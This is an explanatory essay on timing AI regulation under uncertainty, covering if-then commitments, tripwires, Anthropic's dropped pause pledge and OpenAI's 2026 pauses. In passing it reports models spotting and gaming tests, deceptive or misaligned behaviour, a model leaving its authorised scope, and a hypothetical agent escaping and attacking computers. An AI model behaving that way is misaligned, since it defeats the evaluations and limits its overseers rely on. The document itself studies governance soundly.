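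Collingridge also proposed a way out of the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his argument. He wanted governments to make decisions they could correct, for example by keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies that still work tolerably after a mistake. A system of many small units leaves more room for change than a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly on this last criterion because a few companies train it in enormous data centres, although the same concentration makes it easier to inspect.

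An invented example shows how much it helps to be able to reverse a decision. Suppose that a rule costs one unit a year, that good evidence about a danger will arrive in three years, and that starting late would cost an extra 20 units if the danger is real. Acting now is worthwhile if

p > K / (H + K),

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the extra cost of starting late and K is the total cost of the rule if the danger is not real. If the government can repeal the rule when the evidence arrives, K is 3 and the limit is 13%. If the rule would survive for 20 years regardless, K is 20 and the limit is 50%. An unsure government can therefore afford to regulate much earlier if it can easily change its mind. Companies face a similar choice when they release a model. They can withdraw one that runs on their own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people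 have downloaded.

The problem now takes the form of what *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. This is worse than Collingridge's version in one respect, because regulators who wait may still not learn what they need to know. Models have become better at telling a test from real use and more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Evidence also goes out of date. In about a year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour, so a careful study of one year's models may be a poor guide to the next year's.

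### Rules that wait for a trigger

Governments and companies can also decide in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment specifies a dangerous ability, which he calls a tripwire, and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has that ability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deployment, development or both.

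People can support such a rule while disagreeing about AI timelines. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year will expect the rule to require safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it is decades away will expect the rule to require little more than regular testing until then.

Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is an AI that could advise a terrorist on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a terrorist with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist experience. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting that advice, and must store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.

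Nobody can test for this ability directly, because the experiment would involve making real weapons. Researchers could ask volunteers to attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to be dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests show the dangerous ability is near.

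The buffer has to be larger if the safeguard takes longer to build. Suppose that some measure of a model's ability doubles every d months, that developers test it every k months, and that the safeguard takes m months to build while development continues. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test. The trigger must then be no higher than

2^(−(m + k) / d)

of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every four months and developers test every four months (both invented figures), a safeguard that takes two months needs a trigger at 35% of the dangerous level. One that takes a year needs a trigger at about 6%, and one that takes three years needs it at 0.1%, where the rule would catch models that hardly anyone considers dangerous. People can therefore adopt an if-then commitment without agreeing on when the ability will arrive, but they still have to estimate the safeguard's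 maturation time.

In September 2024, Karnofsky thought the practices might be mature enough for formal standards, and then regulation, in as little as about two years. He warned against assuming that if-then commitments could contain extremely dangerous abilities if these arrived within a few years. That December, Karnofsky (2024) argued that releasing early versions and improving them might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) also suggested six abilities that might deserve commitments in advance.

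### When there is no adequate safeguard

An if-then commitment is easiest to keep when a usable safeguard already exists, as one did in 2025 for the models that might have helped novices make biological weapons.

Karnofsky argues in a Carnegie Endowment paper that a developer without an adequate safeguard should not deploy the model or even store it, and probably has to pause further development when there are signs that the tripwire is close. In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies that provided for pauses. Google DeepMind's was looser because the company could respond with additional protocols, such as more precise tests, instead of pausing.

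Security is likely to be ready too late if companies start work on it only once they have a dangerous model. A company can add a filter fairly quickly, but it may need years to secure its buildings, staff and suppliers against a hostile state. Karnofsky hopes that companies will eventually protect their model weights even from foreign intelligence services. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) says that conditional policies can give companies a roadmap for improving security as AI's abilities grow, but discusses how hard such policies are to write for extreme security.

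A developer without the required safeguard can stop, but it can also change the rule or decide that the model has not quite reached the tripwire. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests checking for this by considering what commitments people might have written in 2020, such as one that required a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, or come close, and nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, so under that commitment companies should already have paused.

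This helps reveal when people keep moving a threshold, but someone who writes the 2020 list today can choose triggers that models have already met. A trigger as broad as "looks deceptive" would also cover harmless laboratory results, so meeting it does not prove that a pause is necessary.

Countries could make if-then commitments too. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty that would take effect if frontier AI reached certain "red-line" abilities. One reader asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The objection is strong if the red line is close to the danger or if countries cannot verify that the others have stopped. Setting the red line well short of the danger, and starting inspections before any country reaches it, would answer much of the objection.

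### Which evidence should prompt which decision?

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that set off automatic responses. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that people expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and that people will dispute what one means when a model reaches it. They prefer triggers that make officials reconsider their plans. For example, officials should question any plan that assumes a long timeline if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

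A review leaves room for judgement, but it also lets a reluctant government reconsider without acting. Automatic rules are therefore most useful where a few months of argument could be disastrous, while a review is enough for most other decisions.

The evidence that officials should wait for also depends on the policy:

| Policy | What should prompt a change | What needs to be ready first |
|---|---|---|
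| Safety and security | A demonstrated ability that adds to real-world danger, even before release | Access to unreleased models and people who can test them |
| Support for research and innovation | Nothing in particular, because the work should continue on any timeline | Steady funding and training |
| Help for workers | Measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |

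The last column shows a problem with waiting. A government needs years to pass laws and build programmes for retraining, so it has to start before the job losses appear.

For safety and security, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They think being caught unprepared would be much worse than building model-testing capacity too early. But they warn that people can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution, and that some harms of bad regulation, such as inventions that nobody pursues, are impossible to count. The advice is therefore strongest for measures that are useful on any timeline, such as hiring people who can evaluate models, though even some of those would not be ready on the shortest timelines.

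Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), and several Chinese AI companies contributed. The paper classifies situations, rather than policies, by their urgency and the seriousness of their consequences. It treats a situation as more urgent if harm is already frequent, spreads quickly or leaves little time to intervene. Consequences are more serious if the harm could reach many people, last a long time or be difficult to reverse.

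| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and stop the harm from spreading | Test before deployment, prepare to intervene afterwards, and restrict or postpone use if necessary |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for a long time and adjust as effects appear |

Deciding without a forecast works well for harms that people can already count. Media reports of AI incidents and hazards in an OECD database rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and exceeded 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Greater media attention may explain part of the increase, but officials can already see that AI-assisted fraud is urgent.

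The scheme is harder to apply to a catastrophe that has not happened. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 sees little time to intervene and will want safeguards before deployment. Someone who expects it in 2060 could put the same danger under long-term monitoring. People who disagree about timelines will therefore disagree about urgency, and the scheme cannot settle this because it sets no numerical thresholds. The World Internet Conference nevertheless recommends caution in researching, developing and deploying superintelligence until there is adequate evidence that such systems are safe and controllable.

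Many governments would struggle to follow this advice. The same project assessed how prepared 24 countries were, using public information through August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy AI, or for reporting incidents and near misses. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in testing models or checking that companies comply. The assessment could miss secret preparations, but a good incident-reporting system would probably be publicly known.

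### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the first if-then commitments. It included a pledge to pause AI development if adequate safeguards were not ready, until Version 3 dropped the pledge in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* called the pledge the company's core commitment.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes two of the company's reasons for changing its policy. If Anthropic slowed down and its competitors did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because that could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

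The incentive is a flaw in any rule that lets a company judge its own models. But Anthropic could have dealt with it by letting someone else decide when a model had reached a threshold. Karnofsky had written in 2024 that the long-term success of if-then commitments would probably depend on qualified external auditors and regulation.

Karnofsky led the revision and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a financial interest in the company. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

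In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what. He also said he had always viewed these commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes.

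His 2024 paper partly supports him. It says voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, and suggests an "escape clause" that would release a company if a competitor without similar commitments came close to building more capable models. But the paper also defines an if-then commitment as a promise to delay if necessary, so people had good reason to expect a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

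An escape clause also makes a promise much weaker than it looks. Suppose a company is released from its commitment if any one of its five competitors breaks a similar one. If each competitor has an 80% chance of keeping its commitment and their decisions are independent, the company has only a 33% chance of remaining bound.

The revision implies that competitors could build dangerous systems before safety methods are ready, even if Anthropic stopped. This assumption is plausible when companies are only months apart, but it is a weaker argument against a coordinated pause. One critic said that if competition had forced Anthropic to give up its pledge, the company should publicly ask for such a pause. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry.

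In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, so it was still willing to stop some work without the pledge. But it could now choose when to stop and for how long.

### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused for two weeks in August 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September after further incidents involving its agents. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

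The two pauses reflect different assumptions about time. A two-week pause makes sense if engineers already know roughly what to fix and can fix most of it quickly. The September pause was to last until a condition was met, which suggests that OpenAI was less sure how long the work would take. That makes it closer to an if-then commitment, except that OpenAI chose the condition after the trouble had started and would itself decide when the condition was met.

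A real incident gives a developer a convincing reason to stop because it shows that the danger is not hypothetical, but it comes only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging because internal tests gave the company a reason to act before the public could use the model.

### Laws that start later

Governments have mostly chosen dates or voluntary promises instead of triggers based on what AI can do. These choices also imply assumptions about time, though governments rarely state them:

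| Measure | When it applies | Assumption about time | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | From 2027 and 2028 | Technical standards will be ready by then | Partly stated |
| Audits in Illinois | From 2028 | Good auditors will be available by then, and most of the danger can wait | Inferred |
| White House accord | From September 2026 | Companies can act on promises sooner than Congress can pass a law, or a law is not needed yet | Inferred |
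| China's rules for particular AI services | In stages since 2023 | Officials will have time to revise the rules as AI changes | Inferred |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. When the European Commission proposed postponing these duties in November 2025, one of its main reasons was that the technical standards for complying with them were late. It also wanted to reduce the cost of regulation for companies. The Commission originally wanted the duties to begin once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 at the latest.

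Postponing a rule, unlike postponing a technology, lets the technology spread in the meantime. Companies can keep selling high-risk systems while the standards bodies work, and customers will build more of their business around those systems. By 2028, the systems may be better understood but harder to change, which is the problem Collingridge described.

According to the World Internet Conference, separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the postponement is weak evidence of how the EU sees frontier AI.

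Illinois will require audits from 2028. The wait gives auditors time to agree on methods and train staff, but if Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, the Automated Coder will arrive the same year. A legislature worried about this could require companies to keep records and report incidents in the meantime, since neither depends on a mature auditing profession.

The White House accord could start sooner because it is voluntary. It doesn't show how close its signatories think danger is, because someone who thinks it is close might prefer an imperfect promise now to a law in two years, while someone who thinks it is distant might see no reason for a law. The accord is also easy to abandon, as Anthropic's pledge was. Most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, who count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

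China has written separate rules for generative AI, labels on AI-generated content and services that imitate human interaction. It calls two of the three sets "interim measures", which suggests that officials expect to revise them. Revising rules over time fits Collingridge's advice and is sensible for harms that appear gradually. It offers less protection against a sudden catastrophe, because officials might never get the chance to revise the rules.

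Cooperation between countries is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe development. In September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and the US government also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel can be useful long before the two countries agree on what makes a system safe. If an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before the other government mistook the attack for a deliberate one.
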